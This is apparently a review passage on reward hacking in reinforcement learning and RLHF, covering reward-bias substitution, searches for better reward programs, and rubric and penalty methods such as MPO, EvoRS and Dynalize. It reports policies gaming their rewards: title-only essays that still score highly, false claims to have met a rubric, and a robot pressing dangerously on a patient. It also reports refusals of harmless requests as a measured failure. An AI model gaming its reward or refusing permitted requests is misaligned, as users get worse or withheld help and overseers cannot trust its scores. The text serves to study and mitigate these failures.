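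For a policy with a length bias, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: needless elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. Beigi and colleagues tried four repairs. In three of them, they retrained the policy without the flagged features, with a penalty on them, or with a limit on their total contribution, enforced by an adjustable multiplier. In the fourth, which took the least compute, they sampled several answers from the existing policy, picked the one with the best repaired score, and fine-tuned the policy on it.

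They tested the repairs on three kinds of hacking. For the synthetic task, they used a gold reward as the score. For length bias, they compared answers of the same length, and for excessive caution, they counted refusals of harmless requests.

| Method | Gold reward | Win rate at equal length (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 50.0 | 23.4 |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 54.8 | 18.2 |
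| Length penalty | 3.85 | 56.2 | 16.8 |
| InfoRM (2024 version) | 3.95 | – | 14.5 |
| Drop flagged features | 4.21 | 63.5 | 10.8 |
| Penalise flagged features | 4.38 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
| Limit flagged features | 4.35 | 68.5 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tune on best samples | 4.12 | 71.8 | 11.5 |

Penalizing the flagged features also raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 89.8 to 91.2 percent, so the policy hadn't simply become more permissive.

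The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. It may also remove useful behavior, since five of the 22 length features represent caveats, and seven of the 19 features flagged for excessive caution represent deference and hedging. A caveat that is padding in one answer can be an honest admission of doubt in another. None of the measures in the table would show whether the repaired policy had started to sound overconfident.

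### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this side effect with an ordinary length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, against Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They set $\lambda$ in the length formula above to 0, 4 or 8, and ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each value.

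As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended general-knowledge questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's confidence also became a worse guide to its accuracy, as the chance that it expressed more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

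In the runs without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage rather than RLHF itself. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for training that exploits another bias after designers remove one from the reward. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging because it makes answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

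The experiment doesn't establish that the model lost accuracy this way. Having to be brief might make a small model answer worse for other reasons, and the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy. The researchers also used fixed penalties for length without estimating how much the reward model overrated it, so a smaller penalty might have done less harm.

Length is also correlated with flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. This suggests that a length penalty could encourage flattery, but flattery did not change significantly in the training experiment.

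### Defining the edit and its outcomes

To study such cases in general, Lamparth and colleagues define what it means to remove a bias. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be measurable features of a response, such as its length or how confident it sounds. On some fixed set of test data, find the weighted sum $\sum_j g_j\phi_j$ that best approximates the reward $\tilde R$. The weight $g_i$ is the reward's reliance on feature $i$, and the edit subtracts that feature's part:

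$$M_i(\tilde R) = \tilde R - g_i\,\phi_i$$

If designers measure the edited reward on the same data, its reliance on feature $i$ is exactly zero and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. The edit therefore passes this check regardless of its effect on a policy.

Whether editing the reward removes the hacking or moves it depends on how a policy trained on the edited reward differs from one trained on the original, both in average true reward and in the average level of any other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it has no effect on the true reward once the remaining features are known.

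| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length-penalty experiment falls into the bottom right cell. The labels describe results, not causes. The definition of substitution also counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease, so a length edit that lowered both true reward and overconfidence would count as harmful substitution even though no other bias had replaced the length bias.

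The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate $g_i$. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that was a nonlinear function of the targeted feature, so its estimated slope depended on where the test data lay. Moving only the centre of the test data changed the result from a contaminated success to harmful substitution. Data from human judges and data from AI judges might differ in a similar way.

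### Why a fixed test set cannot certify success

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. The result applies to ranking accuracy, win rates and any combination of such scores, and it holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set.

The proof uses a reward that adds up three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the edit removes length. Only the starting policy varies, while the reward, the edit and the test data stay the same, so every test score does too.

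In this model, KL-penalised training shifts the average of each feature in proportion to its covariance with the reward among the starting policy's responses. Suppose every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 1$. Removing length from the reward then lowers average confidence by the correlation between length and confidence, and average quality by the correlation between length and quality, so a negative correlation produces a rise. If each correlation is 0, 0.5 or −0.5, four starting policies can give four different results.

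| Longer answers from the starting policy tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, but equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| Worse and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| Better, but less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| Better and equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the harmful case, rewarding length had also encouraged detail and hedging, because this policy's longer answers contained more of both, and removing the length reward took away that incentive. The fixed test data don't reveal this effect because they don't show how these features occur together in the responses of the policy being trained.

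The proof depends on the test data being separate from the starting policy, which is normal for public benchmarks. If the data were a sample of the starting policy's own responses, a tester could see the correlations in the table. The tester could then, in principle, predict the trained policy by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, provided the sample covered the rare responses that training makes common.

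Scores based only on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on KL-penalised training as doubling $\beta$. Removing a bias usually changes the spread of the rewards, so it can make the KL penalty relatively stronger or weaker. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, produced the weakest policy.

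A companion theorem gives a test that does work. Developers train one policy on the original reward and another on the edited reward, then measure the true reward and every other spurious feature on both policies' outputs. These measurements always identify the correct outcome. This is almost true by definition, because the same quantities define the outcomes, but the theorem specifies what developers need to measure.

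The measurements are demanding because someone has to assess the true reward independently. A judge with the same flaws as the reward would repeat its errors. The guarantee also covers only the features on the list, and only their averages. If half the answers became more confident and half became less confident, the average might not change.

### Testing published fixes on what policies produce

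Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling to re-test two published methods on five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and reward, then subtracts that curve from the reward. The other, by Fein and colleagues (2026), finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a bias, then removes that direction.

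By the usual measure, the curve-fitting method worked well. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general chatbot requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools responses to different prompts, while best-of-$n$ compares responses to the same prompt. An invented example shows how the two can differ:

| Prompt | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
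|---|---|---|
| First | 100 tokens, reward 3 | 200 tokens, reward 2 |
| Second | 300 tokens, reward 3.5 | 400 tokens, reward 2.5 |

The correlation between length and reward across all four answers is zero, but on each prompt the shorter answer gets a reward one point higher than the longer one.

Something similar happened in the re-test. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers when comparing responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, all five favoured longer answers, and the four strongest did so more than before. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, while GSM8K accuracy dropped by 3.6 points in one case. The method by Fein and colleagues did better, and still improved results for four of the five reward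 models.

The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference training. None provides enough evidence to show that a method removed the hacking without moving it elsewhere. Five, including the two re-tested methods, show true reward falling in at least one setting. Another twelve measured trained or selected outputs and reported improvements, but did not report enough about other biases to rule out that one had replaced the bias removed. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward on a policy's outputs.

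A method without a certificate hasn't necessarily failed. Some of these methods may have removed their target bias without creating another, and even a contaminated success improves true reward. But the review shows that published results usually can't distinguish these cases, and the re-test shows that a correction can appear successful while making a policy's answers worse.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each fix with at least two different starting policies and measuring the outputs' length, confidence and flattery as well as their correctness. If the true reward falls, developers should repeat the test while subtracting only a fraction of the estimated bias. If some fraction improves the true reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the penalized feature probably carried real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer.

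Correcting several biases at once leaves fewer for training to exploit, but the same limits on testing apply. These limits apply again each time developers add a penalty during training, because each correction may create a bias that the next one has to remove.

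## Does rewriting the reward program help when task success can be measured?

A developer who corrects a chatbot's reward has no easy way to tell whether the answers have improved. In robot simulators and games, a short program can check whether the robot lifted the cube or the player reached the exit. Researchers use such checks to search for better rewards. A language model writes the reward as a program, a policy trains on it, and the search keeps or discards the program based on the policy's success rate.

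*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, puts many of these systems into a common framework. Its standard example is a robot that has to lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. The reward adds up points for reaching, lifting and holding. The success measure, or fitness, is the share of attempts that end in a two-second hold. The search tries to solve

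$$\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[F(\mathcal A(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of possible reward programs, $\mathcal A(R)$ is the policy that training produces from reward $R$, and $F$ is the fitness.

Training directly on the fitness $F$ often fails. A robot that moves at random almost never holds a cube for two seconds, so nearly every attempt scores zero, and the scores don't show which attempts came close. The reward program supplies that information, and $F$ measures whether it helped.

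### How Eureka searches

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for later systems. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. Each search then went through five rounds of these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
2. The system trains a policy on each program and measures its fitness.
3. It keeps the best program and records how the fitness and each term of the reward changed during training.
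4. GPT-4 reads this record and revises the program in the next round.

A revision to the reward program can change a number, change the formula for a term or add a new term. Initial programs vary a lot in quality. In one run of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the best of eight initial programs led to 89 percent success and the worst led to no successes.

Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks. Writing 16 drafts and then 16 revisions worked better than writing 32 first drafts. When GPT-4 saw only the task score, without the record of each reward term, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

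All these comparisons use fitness, which the search also selects for. They show that the search finds rewards that lead to higher task success, but not that it reduces hacking, because a policy can fail either by exploiting a reward or by getting too little guidance from it.

### New terms or better numbers?

Eureka changes a reward program's structure and parameters together, whereas $R^{*}$, a system by Li and colleagues, changes them separately. $R^{*}$ keeps a population of reward programs built from modules. To change their structure, it uses a language model to rewrite modules and a crossover step to move modules between programs. For example, a program with a good term for grasping could receive another program's term for lifting.

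To set the reward's parameters, the language model writes several critic programs that compare short segments of behaviour. The system keeps a comparison if at least three of five critics agree, then adjusts the parameters to fit the comparisons it has kept. This is a small version of preference training with programs as the judges. If every critic must choose one of two segments, at least three of the five always agree, so the voting rule excludes a comparison only when critics can abstain or declare a tie.

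Li and colleagues report that, on eight robot tasks, agents learned faster and reached higher final success with these rewards than with Eureka's. But their system has both new modules and better numbers, so the comparison can't show which caused the improvement.

Adjusting a reward's parameters can help even without adding new terms. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) reports that updating only the parameters of a reward written by a language model improved training compared with leaving them fixed. Systems that are also free to change the reward's structure may rarely do so. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most generated rewards are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. The paper suggests that this is likely why extra rounds brought diminishing returns.

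The same paper tested 30 design choices for these searches on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped: ranking rewards by task success, summarising the feedback, showing the language model a longer history, and selecting the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked. None of the four concerns the structure of the reward.

There is better evidence that the way a reward combines its terms can matter. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) have a small language model write formulas that combine a fixed list of scores using weights and arithmetic. They train a policy with each formula, then use that policy's success on validation tasks as the reward for training the language model, so it learns from earlier trials.

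The test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. Each attempt had four scores, one for whether the agent succeeded and one each for the quality of its steps in the first, middle and last third. On types of task that were absent from training, agents succeeded 29.7 percent of the time when trained with a reward for success alone, 30.5 percent with a plain average of the four scores, and 65.0 percent with the formula from the search. The formula used the same inputs as the plain average, so the improvement came from how it combined them. The search could change both the operations (structure) and the weights (parameters), so the result still doesn't show how much each contributed.

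The gains in mathematics were smaller. Training a policy only on whether its answers were correct gave 59.1 percent accuracy on the MATH benchmark. Averaging in three further scores, for formatting and for mentioning the right answer anywhere in the output, lowered this to 54.9 percent. The formula found by the search reached 60.5 percent. A search like this can drop a harmful score, but it is limited to the scores on its list.

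In *MIRA*, Zhang, Xu and Sun (2025) describe a system that revises its reward program during training. A language model first writes a set of reward factors. An inner loop then trains the policy together with a network that combines the factors, fitting this network to sparse records of true outcomes. When an outer loop detects signs of trouble in training, it prompts the language model to edit the reward's structure. They report that on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the system corrected flawed initial rewards, learned faster than strong alternatives and reached better final performance.

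Only the outer loop could add the missing penalty to the courier's reward, and it would need some sign that near misses were a problem.

### Diagnosing a faulty reward

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat a failed reward as a bug to diagnose. Most of their tests use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In its DoorKey tasks, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and it normally earns no reward until then.

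The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward program, and a policy trains on it for 500 trial episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 percent, the system warns of reward hacking. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 percent, it warns that the guidance is too weak. Claude then revises the program using the results, any warnings and a list of common mistakes. After up to three revisions, a new policy trains on the final program for 3,000 episodes.

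The researchers found two main kinds of mistake. One is "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding only about 5 percent of the time. The other is misunderstanding the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions.

Flooding is reward hacking in the usual sense, and fixing it doesn't always require changing the structure of the reward program. Setting the per-step reward to zero would stop the agent from circling, but it would also remove any guidance that reward gave. A single bonus for picking up the key guides the agent without rewarding delay, but the program then has to record whether it has already given the bonus.

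The table shows average success rates over ten random seeds.

| Task | Original reward (%) | First draft (%) | After revision (%) | Written by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 64.3 | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On DoorKey-8×8, the first draft of the reward program raised success to 58.3 percent, and revision raised it to 97.6 percent. Results from the first drafts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 points. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained policies on every combination of five reward programs and five seeds. The choice of program explained an estimated 96 percent of the variation on this task, so a faulty program was the main obstacle. Success on KeyCorridor varied more than the average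 suggests. The median run reached 100 percent, but one reached only 19 percent and another 50. In FourRooms, every added reward made the agent perform worse than it did with the original reward alone.

Several control experiments help to explain the gains:

| What the researchers changed | DoorKey-8×8 (%) | KeyCorridor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full method) | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Kept the list of mistakes, removed the warnings | 87.6 | 70.7 |
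| Removed both, gave only the numerical results | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Trained the first draft for longer instead | 57.9 | 54.8 |

Telling the language model only that its results were poor helped much less than telling it what usually goes wrong. The warnings about the particular run may also have helped, but the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Longer training explains none of the gain on DoorKey-8×8 but may explain some of the gain on KeyCorridor. Picking the best of three first drafts also helped a lot, and the data don't clearly show whether it or revision did better on KeyCorridor.

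The large MiniGrid gains probably came more from fixing ordinary programming errors than from removing incentives to hack. The researchers classified 49 programs that had been revised and found 23 cases of flooding, 17 misunderstandings and 9 others. Misunderstandings were the main problem in MiniGrid, while flooding was the main problem in simulated robots.

The hacking warning also did little good there. In a smaller test with three seeds, success on DoorKey-8×8 was about the same without the warning (95 percent) as with it (93 percent), while success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 percent when the warning was removed. Wang, Tang and colleagues suspect that false alarms had prompted Claude to rewrite rewards that were working. With so few seeds and such variable results, the KeyCorridor difference may be due to chance.

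Two MuJoCo tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, were certain to trigger false alarms. They reward a simulated robot for moving forward and have no yes-or-no test of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero. Because the average reward was still around 2,000, the hacking warning appeared in every round, and Claude responded by removing useful terms from the reward.

The researchers replaced the warning with a check on whether rewards were rising or falling during the trial run. This stopped the false alarms but produced no reliable gain. On HalfCheetah, the revised rewards scored 2,215, against 2,190 for first drafts. On Hopper, they scored 472, while a policy trained for the same total number of episodes on the simulator's own reward scored 882.

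### When the success measure is incomplete

A search over reward programs can discard a good fix if its success measure omits the same thing as the original reward. Suppose the courier robot's owner compares two reward programs, one with a penalty for near misses and one without. With the penalty, the robot takes route A and has no near misses. Without it, the robot takes route B and has three. The owner measures fitness as deliveries minus 0.1 for each minute. Route A scores 5 and route B scores 7.5, so the search discards the program with the penalty. Writing more programs won't help, since any that produces route A will score lower than one that produces route B. If the fitness measure also subtracts the true harm of near misses, the search keeps the penalty.

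*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance for itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their fitness measure may not match what people want. As an alternative, they taught a simulated humanoid to run by having a person describe what was wrong with its movement after each round. The resulting policy was more stable but slower, running at a speed of 5.58 compared with 7.53 for the policy from the automatic search, and 15 of 20 people preferred to watch it.

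In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) measured task success separately from whether the robot followed instructions. One task told a humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The benchmark counts any delivery as a success, and Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package rather than push it.

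Their own system uses a vision-language model to score videos of each policy on every part of the instruction. In one round, the system detected that the robot was pushing the package with its torso, so it rewrote the reward for forward motion, multiplying it by the contact score of whichever hand had less contact. A robot that touches the package with only one hand now gets no reward for moving it forward. This is the same kind of structural change as the gate that made formatting count only for correct answers.

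On the package task, the policy reached a success rate of 1.0 while its score for following the instruction was still 0.30. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68, but a developer watching only the success rate would have seen no reason to continue. Across four humanoid tasks, the system averaged 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, although Eureka succeeded slightly more often.

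This is stronger evidence that redesign reduces hacking than a higher success rate would be, because the researchers measured the unwanted behaviour separately. However, GPT-5 guided the search and GPT-4.1 produced the final scores, both by watching videos, so they could miss the same faults.

Some faults are hard to see on video because a viewer can't easily judge how hard a robot is pressing or how fast it is moving. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors watched clips of trained policies and rated whether each policy completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on simple tabletop tasks, 0.36 for assistive robots, and 0.26 for humanoids.

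The researchers also rated how natural the behaviour looked. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward. The unnatural behaviour was therefore not just an oddity of training, and better search would not remove it while the benchmark scores it this highly.

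The most worrying case was a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the benchmark's main reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's second reward, which is based on human preferences. In a search that ranked policies by the second reward, that low score would have counted against it. For an essay or a piece of advice, though, there may be no reliable measure of success to add.

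## Do penalties and criteria written during training help when quality cannot be checked?

No program can check whether a story is moving or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. Developers who train models on such tasks often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have a language model judge each response against it. With $K$ criteria, a typical reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

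where $s_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for a letter of complaint might give 3 points for stating the problem, 2 for requesting a remedy and 1 for politeness. A rude letter that does the rest earns 5/6.

A rubric rewards only what its criteria cover. If they don't mention honesty, a letter with an invented receipt number isn't penalized. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes such gaps from flawed criteria, which a policy can satisfy without doing the work. Filling a gap requires a new criterion, but a flawed one has to be rewritten.

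The judge can also award points that a response hasn't earned. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The judge sometimes gave these responses high scores. At one point in training, for 41.2 percent of the prompts, all eight responses received full marks, so the rubric could not distinguish between them. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that a judge may still mark a criterion as met after the passage that met it has been deleted.

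Some remedies keep the original list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs defects in a rubric before training. Other methods rewrite the reward during training, after the policy's responses have exposed a fault.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

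In ordinary RLAIF, the AI judge works from the same instructions throughout training. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, add another language model that revises those instructions at regular intervals. Their method, Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), gives this model the current rubric, a sample of recent responses and the judge's scores. Each revision has three steps:

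1. The model looks for inaccurate scores and for loopholes that the policy may be exploiting.
2. For each sampled response, it drafts a revised rubric with new criteria, fuller descriptions or different point ranges.
3. It merges the drafts into one rubric, which the judge uses until the next revision.

The judge's own weights never change, so MPO alters the terms of the reward and leaves the model that applies them alone.

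In the main test, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to write argumentative essays, with 40 revisions during training. GPT-4o then compared essays from different policies. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. Ratings are comparable only within a row.

| Size of judge | Before training | Basic rubric, fixed | Expert rubric, fixed | Rubric refined by GPT-4o, fixed | MPO |
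|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 794 | 984 | 1084 | 970 | 1168 |
| 72 billion parameters | 889 | 1111 | 706 | 1050 | 1244 |

MPO started from the basic rubric, so the gap between those two columns measures the benefit of revising it. The expert rubric worked well with the smaller judge but failed with the larger one, where the policy often wrote only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity", and still received 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeats with the same random seed also failed.

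The MPO policies also hacked their rewards, at times by writing in Chinese, producing only a title or giving extremely short answers. Kim and colleagues report that later revisions dealt with these cases, so MPO seems to have corrected hacking after it appeared rather than prevented it. The final policies also beat ones trained on a rubric refined by hand over more than 60 training runs, with ratings of 1064 against 1003 for the larger judge.

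The benefit was smaller in mathematics, where accuracy was 50.4 percent with MPO and 48.8 percent with the basic instructions. On a test of judgements about real ethical dilemmas, the figures were 68.6 and 63.8 percent.

### Changing how criteria become a score

A new criterion may achieve little if the scoring rule gives it little effect on the score. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 20 pieces of writing that made false claims to authority, for example by citing unsupported statistics. A judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 1 gave them an average of 0.71, and a checklist gave them 0.96. A scorer that deducted points for flaws gave them 0.42.

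Their system, EvoRS, can therefore change the scoring rules and how the reward combines them, as well as the criteria. It represents the reward as a graph of scorers and combining rules. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent responses and their scores, looks for a fault and proposes several edits. The system rescores those responses with the current reward and with each edited version. It adopts an edit only if the edit improves the scores of the problem cases, leaves good responses largely unaffected and still separates responses to the same prompt.

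In one writing run, GPT-5.4 found that responses containing unfilled placeholders and word-count labels were getting high rewards. At step 15 the system added a scorer for such defects and changed the final reward to

$$r = h_{\text{base}} \times h_{\text{guard}}, \qquad 0 \le h_{\text{guard}} \le 1$$

where $h_{\text{base}}$ is the score for quality and $h_{\text{guard}}$ is the new one. A response with a quality score of 0.8 and a guard score of 0.5 earns 0.4. A clean response keeps its quality score but gains nothing extra, so a policy can't earn points for tidiness alone.

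The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for 120 steps with each of several rewards, using the same judge model throughout. Three other language models then graded its performance in conversations where it played a fictional character.

| Reward | Overall | Consistent story | Human-like character | Faithful character | Story quality | Repeated sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
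| No further training | 60.9 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 60.5 | 59.9 | 7.0 |
| One fixed rubric (RLAIF) | 59.9 | 59.1 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 10.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 60.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 55.1 | 15.8 |
| EvoRS | 65.7 | 63.6 | 69.9 | 63.4 | 65.8 | 1.1 |

Both fixed rewards made characters more faithful to their descriptions but less human-like, and made their stories worse. The policy trained on prompt-specific rubrics wrote conversations about 50 percent longer than the original model's. The graders often complained of circular dialogue and scenes that didn't progress. The count of repeated sentences, which doesn't depend on any judge's opinion, supports these complaints.

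EvoRS did slightly better than prompt-specific rubrics on writing tasks. It scored 57.0 on a benchmark, compared with their 56.5, and in 994 direct comparisons it won 502 and lost 463.

Two further experiments limited how EvoRS could change the reward. In one, the policy trained from the start on the final reward that EvoRS had reached. In the other, the system could revise only the criteria. Overall roleplay scores were 60.6 and 61.2, about the same as with no training, so it seems to have mattered both that the reward changed during training and that the system could edit more than the criteria.

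The evidence on hacking is more mixed. The researchers listed types of hacking found in the original model's outputs, hid the list from GPT-5.4, and had another model check every policy for them. In writing, 6.5 percent of outputs from the full system showed one of these types, compared with 14.7 percent for prompt-specific rubrics. But the rate was 5.4 percent when training used the final reward from the start, so a good reward did not have to change during training to keep these types rare. The list for roleplay contained just one type, melodramatic padding, and neither list would cover a type that first appeared during training.

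### Adding penalties to a preference model

A reward model trained on comparisons can capture qualities that nobody managed to put into a rubric. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep such a model for that reason. They cite another 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about chatbot responses even though they were using the same rubric. Their method, Dynalize, subtracts penalties that a language model writes during training:

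$$R_t = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\, n_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for a response at training step $t$, $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for the response, and $n_t$ is the number of penalised behaviours a judge finds in it. The list of penalties in force at any time is called the buffer. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a response that shows four of the listed behaviours loses 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a half-point gap between two responses means that people prefer the higher-scoring one 62 percent of the time.

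Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses, each labeled by whether the reward model scored it above average for its prompt. It looks for faults in the high-scoring responses and can add one penalty per round if it finds the fault in responses to at least two prompts. A separate check rejects any penalty that overlaps with an existing one. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then judges every training response against all current penalties. The system removes a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it. It adds and removes penalties in the background, so training doesn't wait.

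Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks. In clinical counselling, the model wrote the counsellor's next reply in a conversation, and the reward model learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, and the reward model learned from readers' preferences. The researchers measured quality with two outside benchmarks, both graded by a language model. MindEval scores simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

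| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising after the benchmark score had begun to fall. With penalties, the policy scored lower on the reward model but higher on the benchmarks. Even at their best point, the unpenalised runs scored lower on the benchmarks than Dynalize did at the end of training.

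Dynalize's scores also fell from their peaks, by 0.12 in counselling and 1.6 in creative writing, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 without penalties. Some drop is likely in any run, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Still, the results are stronger evidence that the penalties reduced over-optimisation than that they stopped it. The counselling comparison also used only one run of each method.

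The unpenalised policies became very repetitive. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 percent. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The repetition spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning passages naming the online forum that supplied the story prompts rose from 1 to 59 percent.

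Many counselling replies also had more serious faults. When one patient mentioned meeting his wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream, the unpenalised policy responded with a question about what she had been like "on that first date" and then offered him a choice of other topics. The Dynalize policy responded with a question about whether the ice cream place was special. The unpenalised replies averaged more than four of the behaviours that Dynalize had learned to penalise, and more than 90 percent showed at least one. Dynalize replies averaged fewer than two.

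Dynalize makes the reward for a phrase depend on how widely the policy uses it, which no fixed function of a single prompt and response can do. For example, starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but starting most replies that way is not. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect how common the habit is, but GLM 5.2 can because it reads 32 responses together. Under Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as fast as before until a penalty covered it. The buffer can also drop a penalty once a habit disappears.

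Some of the penalties may do harm. Dynalize penalised counsellors' disclaimers, such as "tell me if this misses the mark", because they made replies less direct and confident. This penalty could encourage overconfidence, much as length penalties did in the work on reward bias substitution. The policy's MindEval score for ethical and professional conduct rose from 3.98 to 4.32, which is reassuring, but the benchmark doesn't measure overconfidence separately.

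### Does better training data remove the problem?

Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model without adding penalties, first by giving it more context. In multi-turn training, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model had access to the earlier replies when it scored each new one, so it could have marked down a counsellor who began every reply with "Okay". The MindEval score still rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Access to one conversation is not enough to identify a phrase that the policy uses in every conversation. With Dynalize, the MindEval score stayed high. GLM 5.2 wrote 13 penalties during that run, several for familiar habits such as asking two questions at once.

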